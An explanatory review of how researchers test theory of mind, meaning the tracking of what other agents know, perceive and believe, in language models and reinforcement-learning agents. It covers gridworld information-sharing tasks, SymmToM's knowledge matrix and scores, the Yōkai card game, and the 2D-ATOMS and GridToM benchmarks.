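# Testing whether language models track what other agents know in gridworld information-sharing tasks

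## What these tests ask, and why they use a grid

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists and animal researchers have studied it since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have begun giving similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these tests take place in a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells where agents move, see and sometimes speak under fixed rules. Each agent holds some of the information, a message reaches only the agents close enough to hear it, and the model has to work out what a given agent knows after the messages are sent.

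For example, a small grid might represent a design studio where Ann, Bob and Carla are preparing a poster. There are three information pieces, which are items that an agent either knows or lacks: Page Size, Font Choice and Colour Palette. All three agents know who started with which pieces. Bob is in the cell next to Ann, and Carla is on the far side of the room. Ann tells Bob the Font Choice. Carla can see them talking but is too far away to hear what they say.

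| Agent | Knew at the start | Heard the message? | Knows now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | All three pieces | Spoke it | All three pieces |
| Bob | Page Size | Yes | Page Size, Font Choice |
| Carla | Page Size, Font Choice | No | Page Size, Font Choice |

Filling in the last column takes little more than knowing the hearing range, which is the set of cells around a speaker where other agents learn what the speaker says. But the tests usually go further. A percept is what an agent sees or hears, as distinct from what it concludes. Bob hears Ann's words, while Carla only sees two people talking. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, given its percepts and what it knew before, so Bob believes (correctly) that he still lacks the Colour Palette. An intention is what the agent means to do, given its beliefs. Bob wants the missing piece, Ann has it and Carla doesn't, so he will probably stay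 where he is. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) uses these three notions in the same order, because each depends on the one before.

Asking about the action separately from the belief is useful because a model can get one right and the other wrong. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave short stories to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time.

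The case is harder when Carla is the target agent, the one the question is about. Her beliefs about the poster are first-order because they concern the world, while her belief about what Bob knows is second-order because it concerns another agent's knowledge. If she assumes Ann was trying to help, she can infer that Ann told Bob something he didn't know, either Font Choice or Colour Palette. Nothing Carla saw favours one over the other, so the right answer to "what does Carla think Ann told Bob?" is both possibilities, even though the reader knows it was Font Choice.

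That uncertainty affects what Carla does. If she wants to help Bob, the only useful thing she could tell him is Font Choice. She thinks there is an even chance that he needs it, so she may well walk over and tell him. An observer who sees the whole scene knows that the trip is wasted. The prediction also depends on attitude, meaning whether an agent wants another to learn (cooperative) or not to learn (obstructive). If Carla had thought Ann was obstructive, she would have guessed that Ann only repeated the Page Size, which everybody already knew.

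In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of experts and recommended "mentalizing" as the name for the general ability to attribute mental states. They suggested reserving "theory of mind" for one way of exercising that ability, which is to apply folk knowledge about how minds work. 80% of the panel agreed with that definition. Papers on language models mostly still use "theory of mind" for the ability itself, and in that sense the term implies nothing about how a model arrives at its answers.

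### The Sally-Anne test, and what changes when agents talk

In the best-known test of theory of mind, children hear a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The children are then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally has a false belief, one that was reasonable given what she saw but is no longer true. Children generally start to get this right at around four. In a second-order version, the question is what one character believes another character believes.

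Psychologists have relied on false beliefs because, when Sally's belief is true, a child can answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

The standard story, though, is close to useless as a measure of current language models. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 all scored full marks on both the first-order and second-order versions. They also found reasoning traces that identified the story as a classic false-belief test, and a model that recognises the test might simply recall the answer.

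Their altered stories were more revealing. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Because the flower was on the chest, not in it, Adu would see that it was gone on walking back in. Every model scored zero on this story. Claude's summary of its reasoning labelled the story a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of picturing the room, and doubt that rote matching explains it. On either explanation, the models were wrong about what Adu could see. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and may not score zero.

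Tests built on communication focus on that step. In the Sally-Anne story, the evidence is one absence, which the narrator usually points out, but in the studio the model has to work out from the agents' positions who could hear each message. Sally ends up mistaken about the marble, whereas an agent that misses a message typically just doesn't know the information, and may be aware that it doesn't. The model may also have to track several agents and pieces of information at once, and sometimes, as with Carla, the best answer is that the target agent can't tell.

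A grid isn't strictly necessary for this kind of test. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 written conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey steps out for coffee, the others discuss Linda's new dog, and the model must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The correct answer is that she doesn't know. All of the theory-of-mind questions in *FANToM* depend on who is aware of a piece of information, but characters miss it by leaving the conversation rather than by standing too far away, as they would in a grid test.

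### Two conditions for a valid test

Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic theory-of-mind tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. They set two conditions that a test must meet to require this, and designers of language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have since adopted these conditions.

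A test meets Kim and colleagues' "non-merging" condition only if it requires the test taker to distinguish other people's mental states from their own. In their example, you and your friend both think the television remote is on the sofa. If someone asks you where your friend thinks it is, answering "on the sofa" doesn't show whether you consulted your friend's belief or only your own.

A language model reads the entire transcript, so it sees everything that happens in it. For Font Choice, at least, a question about Bob is therefore a weak test, because Bob heard the message and the model read it. A question about Carla is much better, because she lacks information that is in the model's input. A model that merges her knowledge with its own will predict that Carla won't bother telling Bob the Font Choice. This kind of error does occur. De Haan and colleagues recorded only one wrong answer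 on the Sally-Anne stories, and it came from Grok-3-mini, which had pooled the knowledge of two characters.

The other condition, called "mentalizing", is that a simpler process must not be enough to pass the test. For instance, recognising that a laughing person is happy may require only recognising laughter. With language models, the usual worry is that they can rely on the wording. If the narrator states that Carlos didn't see someone move the apple, the answer is nearly given. A model can also score well by picking the option that shares the most words with the text, so Kim and colleagues wrote wrong options with high word overlap to make this shortcut lead to mistakes.

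Bortoletto and colleagues argue that their grid test meets the mentalizing condition because a model has to combine positions, events and each agent's starting knowledge, and no single surface cue is enough. That seems right about surface cues, but a sceptic can point out that the task is still bookkeeping, since it involves finding the agents within range of each message and adding the piece to their lists. A few lines of code can do that with no concept of a mind, and a program of roughly this sort produces the answer key. Questions about Carla are harder to reduce to bookkeeping because they need an assumption about what Ann was trying to do, but a programmer could code that assumption too.

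How much this matters depends on what the score is for. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, and on that view, reliably keeping track of what other agents know is what matters. Someone who wants evidence that a model understands minds roughly as people do will need more than a grid test.

### What a grid buys, and what it costs

Researchers use a grid mainly because it gives them an exact answer key. The program that runs the scene records every agent's position and every message, so nobody has to judge who heard what. Answer keys for written conversations are more error-prone. Kim and colleagues had crowdworkers check theirs and threw out about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* that researchers can measure a simulated agent's beliefs objectively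 and report its percepts with perfect accuracy, which no one can do with a child or a chimpanzee. The answer key is less exact for intentions, because the program can only work out what a sensible agent would do, given an assumed set of goals.

Code can also generate new scenes in bulk, which matters because published tests tend to end up in training data. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 matched human performance on established false-belief tasks, and that critics replied that the model had probably seen those tasks in training. A generator can get around this by varying rooms, starting positions and paths. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) introduces GridToM, a dataset of 1,296 video-text pairs produced this way, each on a 10×7 map with three rooms and two agents. But new scenes don't necessarily pose new problems. According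 to the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), those 1,296 samples cover 27 map layouts, and a model that has learned the underlying pattern may do equally well on any of them.

A grid also lets the designer control who perceives what. In GridToM, an agent in a room with a closed door can't perceive what happens outside, and so can end up with a false belief. In a test with messages, distance can keep an agent from receiving one. A designer can move Carla next to Ann, change nothing else, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Ordinary stories rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) makes the related point that story-based tests contain only high-level episodes, whereas a grid can include spatial relations, limited views and the exact path an agent took.

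The grid also makes these tests artificial. In the studio, an agent knows whatever it hears. Nobody mishears, forgets, doubts the speaker or stops paying attention, and the hearing range ends at a definite cell. A model could track knowledge perfectly under these rules and still misjudge what a colleague learned from a noisy meeting.

A grid test also requires the model to read a spatial layout, either from an image or from rows of text characters. A model that misjudges whether two agents are adjacent will get the belief question wrong because of that spatial error. Written stories can pose a similar problem. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a variant of the false-belief task in which a bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn but is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the transparency. Later work found that many errors of this kind disappeared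 when the prompt stated what such details imply, which suggests that the models could reason about the belief well enough but had missed that the character could see through the bag.

A test designer can't fully avoid this. Telling the model that Carla heard nothing removes the spatial problem but gives away much of the answer. If the model must work that out from the grid, the inference is preserved, but the test also measures spatial reading. A separate percept question, like those Bortoletto and colleagues include, at least helps show where an answer went wrong.

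### Where the grids came from

Researchers used gridworlds to study machine theory of mind before they used them to test language models. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network named ToMnet to watch agents move around 11×11 grids and predict what they would do next. One part of the network condensed an agent's past episodes into a summary of its character, another condensed the current episode into a summary of its present mental state, and a third used both summaries to make predictions. ToMnet was nothing like a chatbot, but the experiment set a pattern for later tests.

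The relevant experiment was a Sally-Anne test without words. Each agent could see only a 5×5 window around itself. It had a favourite among four objects, but had to step on a marked cell before collecting it. When it stepped on that cell, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that saw its favourite move away became much less likely to turn back towards the old spot. An agent too far away to see the swap carried on as before, acting on a false belief. ToMnet, which could see the whole grid, had to predict the behaviour of agents it had not encountered before.

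ToMnet's predictions of an agent's behavior correctly changed after nearby swaps and mostly stayed the same after distant ones, though it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. More surprisingly, the same pattern appeared in a ToMnet trained without any swaps.

It is hard to say whether this satisfies the mentalizing condition. A network could do well by learning that agents react to nearby things and ignore distant ones, which requires no notion of belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues were fairly cautious on this point, and credited the result to watching competent agents rather than to anything special in the network. They later trained a version that reported the agents' beliefs explicitly, but it learned from beliefs the agents themselves reported. They doubted that this would scale, because observers in the real world rarely have direct access to what others believe.

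Three years later, Michelson and colleagues proposed collecting many such tests in a single gridworld "ToM-Testbed", which they were still building at the time. They reviewed 21 candidate tasks from research on people and animals. Their worked example was the competitive feeding task, which researchers had run on chimpanzees to study reasoning about knowledge.

Much of their argument was about controls, which they illustrated with a honeybee experiment. Experimenters took foraging bees to flowers on a boat in the middle of a lake. The foragers flew home and danced to indicate the place, but no other bees went. When the boat was near the far shore, other bees did set out. The hive may have found flowers in the middle of a lake implausible, or the foragers may have just smelled of lake water. So the experimenters moved the hive to a field with no lake and put flower stations in matching positions.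 The other bees still preferred the station that corresponded to the shore.

Michelson and colleagues wanted every gridworld task to have variations that could rule out simple explanations in the same way. Even then, they did not expect any set of tests to support a conclusion as convenient as "has ToM".

Each of ToMnet's agents was alone in its grid, with no other agent to communicate with. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduced speech, using agents that can all speak, listen, see one another and move.

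## SymmToM: an information-gathering game for trained agents

The players in SymmToM are small neural networks rather than language models. They learn by reinforcement learning, playing the game thousands of times and gradually favouring actions that earn more reward. They move, speak and collect points, but nobody asks them what another agent knows. The game is relevant here because *ToM-SSI* later tested language models using the same basic design, in which agents see the whole grid, hear only at short range and pass pieces of information to their neighbours.

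### The rules

Several agents stand on a square grid, and each starts with some of the information pieces. On every turn, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and it can say one piece that it knows. In the experiments of Sclar and colleagues, agents can see the whole grid but hear only speakers in the cells immediately around them. To keep the game manageable, Sclar and colleagues made the simplification that agents also know which pieces everyone started with.

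An agent earns a point for each new piece of information it hears and a point for each listener who learns something new from what it says.

Without recharge bases, the agents would do best to huddle together and share every piece, after which they would have nothing left to do. Each agent has its own base, a fixed cell on the grid. If it steps there while holding every piece, it gets a large reward of (n − 1) × c points for n agents and c pieces, which is 12 points with three agents and six pieces. It also forgets everything it learned from others, so it keeps only the pieces it started with and has to collect the rest again.

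The bases also make an agent's beliefs about what others know go out of date. Bob may have known the Font Choice five turns ago but forgotten it when he visited his base, so an agent tracking what Bob knows has to notice the visit.

Sclar and colleagues call this kind of setting symmetric because every agent has the same abilities. ToMnet only watched other agents, and in many earlier communication tasks one agent could only speak and the other could only listen. In SymmToM, each agent has to speak, listen and watch the others, and all of them have incomplete information.

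### The knowledge matrix

The agents use MADDPG, a standard training method. One network picks each agent's actions from what the agent currently observes, and a second network, used only in training, evaluates those actions using information about all the agents. In basic MADDPG, the first network has no memory, so an agent can't recall which pieces of information it has heard.

To fix this, Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a knowledge matrix, K. It has a row for each piece and a column for each agent, with a 1 wherever the matrix's owner believes that the agent knows the piece. The owner's network receives K along with the positions on the grid. After each turn, the program updates every cell of K like this:

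K(t) = (F or S or K(t−1)) and not (B and E)

F is 1 if the agent started with the piece, K(t−1) is the cell's value on the previous turn, and S is 1 if the agent has just learned the piece. An agent therefore counts as knowing a piece if it started with it, already had it or has just heard it. B is 1 if the agent is standing on its base, and E is 1 if it holds all the pieces. When both are 1, the agent has recharged and its column goes to zero. (Read literally, the formula also clears the pieces it started with, but F puts them back on the next turn.)

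The program computes E from K, so E is only the owner's belief about whether the other agent holds everything. A mistake in K can make the owner miss a recharge or believe one happened when it didn't.

S is the hard part, and it has three sources:

- **What the owner said (S₀).** Every agent in range of the owner now knows the piece.
- **What the owner heard (S₁).** The owner now knows the piece, and so does every other agent in range of the speaker, including agents too far from the owner to hear the owner speak.
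- **What others said out of earshot (S₂).** The owner can see that two agents are close enough to talk, but it has to guess what they said, if they said anything.

Only one version of these agents learns to track knowledge, by learning to estimate S₂. For the others, programmers wrote the update rule, and training only teaches the agents how to use the result. The experiment therefore tests whether a record of who knows what helps an agent play well, but it doesn't show whether a network could learn to keep that record unaided.

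### One turn, worked through

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla stand side by side in a row, with Bob in the middle, at the start of a game. Ann has Page Size, Bob has Font Choice and Carla has Colour Palette. They all speak at once, each saying the only piece they have. Bob hears both of the others, but Ann and Carla are two cells apart and can't hear each other. Carla's matrix now looks like this:

| Piece | Ann | Bob | Carla |
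|---|---|---|---|
| Page Size | 1 (started with it) | ? (S₂) | 0 |
| Font Choice | 1 (S₁) | 1 (started with it) | 1 (S₁) |
| Colour Palette | 0 | 1 (S₀) | 1 (started with it) |

Only one cell is in doubt. Carla knows that Page Size was the only piece Ann could have said, but she can't be sure Ann said it, because a SymmToM agent that tries to say a piece it doesn't have says nothing. Poorly trained agents often make this mistake.

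Sclar and colleagues tried three ways of filling in that cell. The conservative version leaves out any talk Carla didn't hear, so she puts a 0. In the greedy version, Carla assumes that Ann said whatever would earn Ann the most points immediately, meaning the piece that the fewest agents in range know, so Carla puts a 1. The estimated version uses another small network to give each possible message a probability, so the cell can hold a fraction. If Bob had two neighbours whom Carla couldn't hear, and each had a 50% chance of saying Page Size, the chance that he heard it from at least one of them would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%.

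The choice matters on later turns. Bob now has all three pieces, so he walks to his base and recharges. A conservative Carla thinks he was still missing Page Size, so she doesn't register the recharge. She still believes he knows the Colour Palette, which he has just forgotten, and may miss a point for telling him again. A greedy Carla correctly concludes that he has forgotten it. But if Ann had said nothing, a greedy Carla who saw Bob cross his base would wrongly conclude that he had forgotten the Colour Palette.

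### What the agents scored

Sclar and colleagues compared these three versions with four other players. The plain MADDPG agent, which has no memory, serves as a lower bound. A recurrent agent has a general-purpose memory and must learn what to store in it. The oracle baseline receives every agent's true knowledge on every turn, so it has nothing to infer. The fourth player is a hand-written heuristic that involves no learning. Its agents go to the centre of the grid and recite their pieces in rotation until they have the full set, then visit their bases and come back.

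The researchers used twelve settings, combining grids 6 or 12 cells wide, three or four agents, and one, two or three times as many pieces as agents. In each setting, they trained each kind of learning agent nine times, using different random seeds, for 60,000 episodes per run. An episode lasted 30 turns on the small grid and 60 on the large one. Because performance sometimes collapsed late in training, they took the best saved version from each run and averaged its reward over 1,000 further episodes.

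These are the average rewards per agent in four of the twelve settings:

| Player | 3 agents, 6×6 grid, 3 pieces | 3 agents, 6×6 grid, 6 pieces | 3 agents, 12×12 grid, 6 pieces | 4 agents, 12×12 grid, 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 18 | 33 | 14 |
| Recurrent | 39 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Conservative | 36 | 26 | 55 | 16 |
| Greedy | 37 | 26 | 61 | 16 |
| Estimated | 41 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
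| Oracle | 42 | 48 | 40 | 33 |
| Heuristic | 39 | 53 | 58 | 99 |

Knowing what the others know seems to help. Across all twelve settings, the oracle earned 127% more than the memoryless agent on average. The best of the three matrix versions earned 42% more than the recurrent agent, but this figure slightly overstates the advantage because it uses whichever version did best in each setting. It is also raised considerably by the 12×12 grid with three agents and six pieces, where the greedy agent scored 61 and the recurrent agent 24. Without that setting, the advantage is about 32%.

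Guessing about unheard talk helped little. The greedy agent beat the conservative one in seven settings, tied in three and lost in two, mostly by a few points, and the scores often varied more than that between runs. The estimated version did only about as well as the agent with no memory, although it should have been the best because it can represent doubt. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the extra network made learning harder. The gains therefore came mostly from S₀ and S₁, which follow mechanically from who stood where, and very little came from the one part that requires an assumption about what another agent was trying to do.

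### Why reward is an indirect measure

Sclar and colleagues use reward as their main measure because they reason that an agent can't gather information efficiently without considering what others know. They acknowledge that reward tests theory of mind only indirectly, and their results suggest that the two are only weakly related.

The clearest case is the heuristic, which tracks its own pieces but ignores everyone else's, and still outscored the oracle in nine of the twelve settings. With four agents and twelve pieces on the large grid, it scored three times as much as the oracle. Staying near a group of agents and sharing every piece it has is a very good strategy because some agent nearby usually needs the next one.

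The recharge rewards also strongly affect the score. With three agents and six pieces, an agent starts with two pieces and earns 4 points for hearing the other four, then 12 for reaching its base. On the small grid, the gap between the oracle's 48 points and the greedy agent's 26 is less than the reward for two base visits. An agent that tracks knowledge perfectly will still score badly if it takes an indirect route to its base.

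The greedy and conservative agents beat the oracle on the large grid with three agents and six pieces. True information can't be less useful than a guess at it, so the oracle must have learned to play less well. Scores in that setting also varied widely, with standard deviations of 26 for the greedy agent and 34 for the conservative one. The oracle's score is therefore a poor upper bound, and the gap between it and another agent's score doesn't measure how much that agent failed to infer.

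Some of the other measurements come closer to measuring knowledge tracking. Sclar and colleagues counted how often an agent told its neighbours something they all knew when it had a piece of information that at least one of them lacked. With three agents and six pieces on the small grid, the oracle did this about 13 times in a 30-turn episode, compared with 9 for the conservative agent. The oracle wasted over a third of its turns this way even though it was given the true state of everyone's knowledge. The recurrent agent made this mistake 64% more often than the oracle on average across the settings. The conservative and greedy agents were more prone to a different error, trying to say pieces they didn't have.

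The researchers also staged scenes in which they controlled the other agents and checked where the trained agent went. In one scene on the small grid, the agent should go right only if it assumes that two agents on the left, whom it can't hear, have been playing well. The greedy agent has that assumption built in, but it succeeded in only 25% of trials. The conservative agent and the oracle never succeeded. Results varied widely between training runs, and the best of the nine greedy runs succeeded 79% of the time. On the large grid, every agent failed every time.

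Trained agents scored much higher, between 69% and 76%, in a scene meant to test second-order reasoning. The trained agent had to anticipate that another agent would head for a third one, and go to meet it. The best untrained agent scored 33%, so training helped. But the agent with no memory, which keeps no record of what anyone knows, scored 74%, so an agent can do well in this scene without tracking beliefs. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the other agent's movements gave the trained one feedback along the way.

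The staged scenes also have a weakness, because the researchers usually had to freeze the other agents to control a scene. An agent trained among moving players might take that stillness to mean that the others have nothing to gain from meeting it.

Sclar and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. Their agents trained together, so they could have developed private signals, such as a movement that stands for a particular message. The researchers saw no obvious sign of this, but if it did happen, a team could earn a high reward through habits that only its own members understand.

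### Yōkai: a later test with unfamiliar partners

Researchers can check for such habits with a newer game. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) adapts a cooperative card game for reinforcement-learning agents. The same three researchers also made *ToM-SSI*.

In the version they mostly used, two players have nine face-down cards in three colours and must arrange them so that each colour forms a connected group. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. The partner sees which cards the player looked at but not their colours. Hints are the only explicit messages. A hint can show more than one colour, can be wrong, and locks the card underneath in place.

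Players therefore have to learn from each other's moves. Say you know that one card is blue. Your partner looks at it and at a second card that you have never seen, then moves the blue card next to the second. You can infer that the second card is probably blue too.

The scoring rewards players who rely on such inferences. They can stop the game at the start of a turn, and if the groups are complete, they score 5 points for every hint card still face down. Otherwise they lose. With four hint cards, a pair that uses all of them correctly gets only 4 points, while a pair that stops at once on a lucky deal gets 20. Ruhdorfer and colleagues treat the share of games that players end early and win as a measure of belief tracking, since players who stop early are usually trusting their beliefs about cards they haven't seen. This measure is still indirect, but players can't simply recite everything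 they know, as SymmToM's heuristic does.

The 2025 agents did badly. Five people playing 25 games won 95% of them and successfully ended 65% early. The best agent won 72% and never successfully ended a game early, even though the program kept showing it the cards it had already seen. In a staged scene where the best move depended on inferring a card's colour from the partner's last move, Ruhdorfer and colleagues had the agents rank all of their roughly one thousand possible actions. The two kinds of agent tested ranked the best move 87th and 99th on average, while moves that needed only memory averaged around 13th.

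Better training improved the agents' results within a year. In the final version of the paper, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) report agents that successfully ended 89% of games early, well above the human figure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human sample is tiny and the agents still had the memory aid, which the people didn't. When the researchers removed the aid from one of their strongest types of agent, its success rate fell to zero, and a version with a better built-in memory reached only 1%.

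Changing partners produced the more important result. The agents succeeded in 89% of games with the partners they trained with, but in only 18% when Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired them with agents that had gone through the same training separately. When these mixed pairs did stop early, they won only half the time, compared with 92% for the original pairs.

The likely reason is that partners develop private conventions. For instance, a pair might get used to collecting the first colour it finds in one particular corner, a habit that is informative only to a familiar partner. The training method Other-Play discourages this by randomly recolouring and rotating the board each agent sees, so that "the top-left corner" means something different to each. Agents trained this way did slightly worse with familiar partners (84%) but much better with strangers (63%).

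SymmToM has the same problem, because all its reward figures come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. Those figures alone don't show how much of an agent's success would carry over to new partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that Yōkai satisfies all of Sclar and colleagues' conditions for a symmetric test, so the drop from 89% to 18% in Yōkai suggests that a good score in such a game may depend on familiar partners.

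## A 2023 pilot that described grid scenes to language models in words

SymmToM and Yōkai measure knowledge tracking only indirectly, through how well agents play. A more direct test is to describe a scene to a language model and ask about the agents in it. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, a 2023 paper by Ziqiao Ma, Jacob Sansom, Run Peng and Joyce Chai, reports a pilot study that did this.

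They wanted to test more than knowledge, so they borrowed seven kinds of mental state from developmental psychology. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, had found 220 tests in 830 studies of children up to age five, and sorted what the tests measure into these seven categories. The pilot covers them with nine tasks:

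| Mental state | What the model had to judge | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions (two tasks) | The agent's next move; which of three subgoals it is pursuing | 3 |
| Desires | Which of two kinds of object the agent prefers, if either | 3 |
| Percepts | Whether the agent sees only three cells ahead or has no limit | 2 |
| Knowledge | Whether the agent knew where an object was | 2 |
| Beliefs (two tasks) | Where an agent thinks a ball is; where one agent thinks another thinks it is | 2 |
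| Emotions | How an onlooker feels about an agent who pushed someone into a lake, or who pulled them out | 2 |
| Non-literal communication | Whether an agent's claim about its own movements is true | 2 |

A tenth task, the "reality check", asks which of two objects the agent is closer to at the end of its path, a question that doesn't involve mental states. The researchers released the questions as *2D-ATOMS* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) and described them as a proof of concept.

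### From grid to text

Each prompt begins with the size of the grid and a list of the objects with their positions, colours and identifying letters. It then lists the agents and the moves they can make. The prompt also gives their goals and what they can see, unless that would give away the answer. The grid appears as rows of characters, with W for a wall and an arrow-like symbol for an agent. Finally, a numbered list gives every move and the agent's position and direction after it.

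In one example, an agent has to go to either a grey key in the cell just below it or a red box two columns to the right and two rows down. It starts facing left. It turns to face the key, but then turns again, walks two cells right and turns to face down. The box is now straight ahead, so the agent's next move should be forward.

The list gives the agent's position after every move, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. The model still has to relate those coordinates to the walls and doors.

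### Judging knowledge from a path

In the knowledge task, an agent must pick up two objects in a set order from two of four rooms. It knows where one of them is but has to search for the other. The model receives the layout and the agent's whole path, and must answer whether the agent already knew where a particular object was.

Suppose the agent starts in room A, with a red ball in room B and a blue ball in room D. It has to get the red ball first, and it goes straight to B. If it then goes straight to D, it probably knew where the blue ball was, but if it first enters C and leaves without a ball, it probably didn't.

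In the design studio, the model works out what Bob knows from what he heard. Here it has to reason backwards, from what the agent did to what the agent knew. That only works if the agent behaves sensibly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) explicitly assumes, for a similar problem, that agents take something close to the shortest path to their goal. It also notes that the early part of a path usually fits several explanations.

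Even a complete path can be ambiguous. An agent that doesn't know where the blue ball is might try D first and take the same path as an agent that knows. If it chooses between C and D at random, this will happen half the time. If half of the agents know where the ball is, a quarter of all paths will contain a detour. The other three quarters will be direct, and two thirds of those will belong to agents that knew, so even a perfect reasoner could judge whether an agent knew correctly only 75% of the time.

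Ma and colleagues don't mention removing lucky paths, so a perfect score may not have been possible. But they guarded against a similar problem in the next-move task by never stopping a path at the exact point where the routes to the two objects split.

A model can also go wrong by misreading the layout, before it makes any inference about what an agent knows. If the only way to D is through C, an agent that passes through C isn't taking a detour. A model that misreads the doors will mistake this route for a search, even if it correctly links searching to ignorance.

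A newer test, *SpatialToM* (2026), combines both directions of reasoning. In its knowledge task, a model must infer what another agent knows from what that agent has observed and done. An agent still knows about objects it saw earlier that are now out of view, and its actions can reveal what is inside a closed container.

### Beliefs and a false claim

The belief tasks are a grid version of the Sally-Anne test. Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red then goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3. The model gets two printed boards, one with the ball in Room 2 and one with the ball in Room 3, and has to choose the one that matches Red's belief, which is the board with the ball in Room 2.

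The second-order version continues the story. Green goes into Room 2 and shuts the door, and then Red goes into Room 3 and sees the ball. Red now knows where the ball is, but Green didn't see Red find it, so Green still thinks that Red believes the ball is in Room 2.

In the deception task, an agent is supposed to visit every object on the grid but visits only some. It then claims to have visited a particular object, and the model must say whether this is true. Ma and colleagues count this as understanding lies, which seems generous because the model only has to check whether the path reaches the object. It doesn't have to decide whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or made a mistake.

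This is also the only task built around something an agent says, and no other agent in the scene learns anything from the claim. In the other tasks, the model has to infer knowledge and belief from movement and lines of sight. The pilot therefore doesn't test the central skill in SymmToM, keeping track of who has heard which message.

### What the models scored

Ma and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 100 questions per task. In the zero-shot condition, the model saw only the question and had to reply with a single letter. The one-shot condition added a solved example, and the chain-of-thought condition asked the model to reason step by step. Some prompts were too long for the models, so a few results are missing. The researchers' poster for *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* gives these average scores:

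| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 65.7% | Not given |

Guessing would average about 45% across the ten tasks, so GPT-3.5 was barely ahead of chance.

Ma and colleagues show each task's score in a bar chart but give exact figures for only two tasks. GPT-4 identified the agent's current subgoal 91% of the time zero-shot and 96% with an example. On the reality check, it scored 83% zero-shot and 95% with an example, while GPT-3.5 reached 78% with chain-of-thought. If GPT-4's zero-shot score of 60.9% is a simple average of all ten tasks, it averaged only about 54% on the other eight, where guessing would get 46%. The researchers single out preferences, limits on perception, missing knowledge and higher-order beliefs as weak points.

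A model could earn the two high scores without tracking the layout of the rooms, because the subgoals always come in the same order: pick up a key, go through a door, and reach an object in the next room. It could find the current subgoal by checking whether the list of moves already includes picking up the key and opening the door.

The reality check is even easier. The last line of the list gives the agent's final position and the prompt gives the objects' positions, so the model only has to compare two distances. It can pass without following the path or accounting for the walls. GPT-4's 95% score on this check therefore doesn't rule out spatial errors in the other tasks.

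That makes most of the wrong answers hard to diagnose. Errors in the deception task almost certainly come from failing to follow the path, since the task requires little else. In the knowledge task, a model might have missed the detour, or noticed it but failed to infer what it implied. In the belief tasks, it might have missed that Red's door was shut. Questions about which rooms the agent entered, or whether Red could see Green, would have helped to separate these cases, but the pilot doesn't include any.

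Tracking positions on a text grid isn't trivial even for some newer models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grid navigation problems. The study used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The probes located the agent and its goal less accurately on bigger grids, although the average distance between the predicted and true positions stayed limited. The drop in accuracy could be partly due to the probes themselves.

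Models have become much better at reasoning about beliefs since 2023. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports perfect scores for frontier models on a short written test of second-order beliefs. That test is simpler than the pilot's because it asks what someone who knows the truth thinks a mistaken person believes. In the pilot, Green is wrong about what Red believes, and the model has to work this out from a list of coordinates.

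### GridToM: the same scene with a door open or closed

A model could also score very well on the pilot's belief questions by always choosing the ball's old location, since that is the right answer in every scene described above. Ma and colleagues mention varying what each agent sees, but they don't report separate scores for cases where the agent's belief is true.

GridToM, the video dataset from *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, does separate them. In a typical scene, White walks into a red room while Yellow watches. Yellow goes into a green room, and then White moves from the red room to a purple one. If Yellow leaves its door open, it sees the move and believes White is in the purple room. If Yellow closes the door, it still believes White is in the red room. The dataset has 648 pairs of open-door and closed-door scenes, made by combining 27 maps with two sets of starting positions,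 two sets of starting directions and six orders of room visits.

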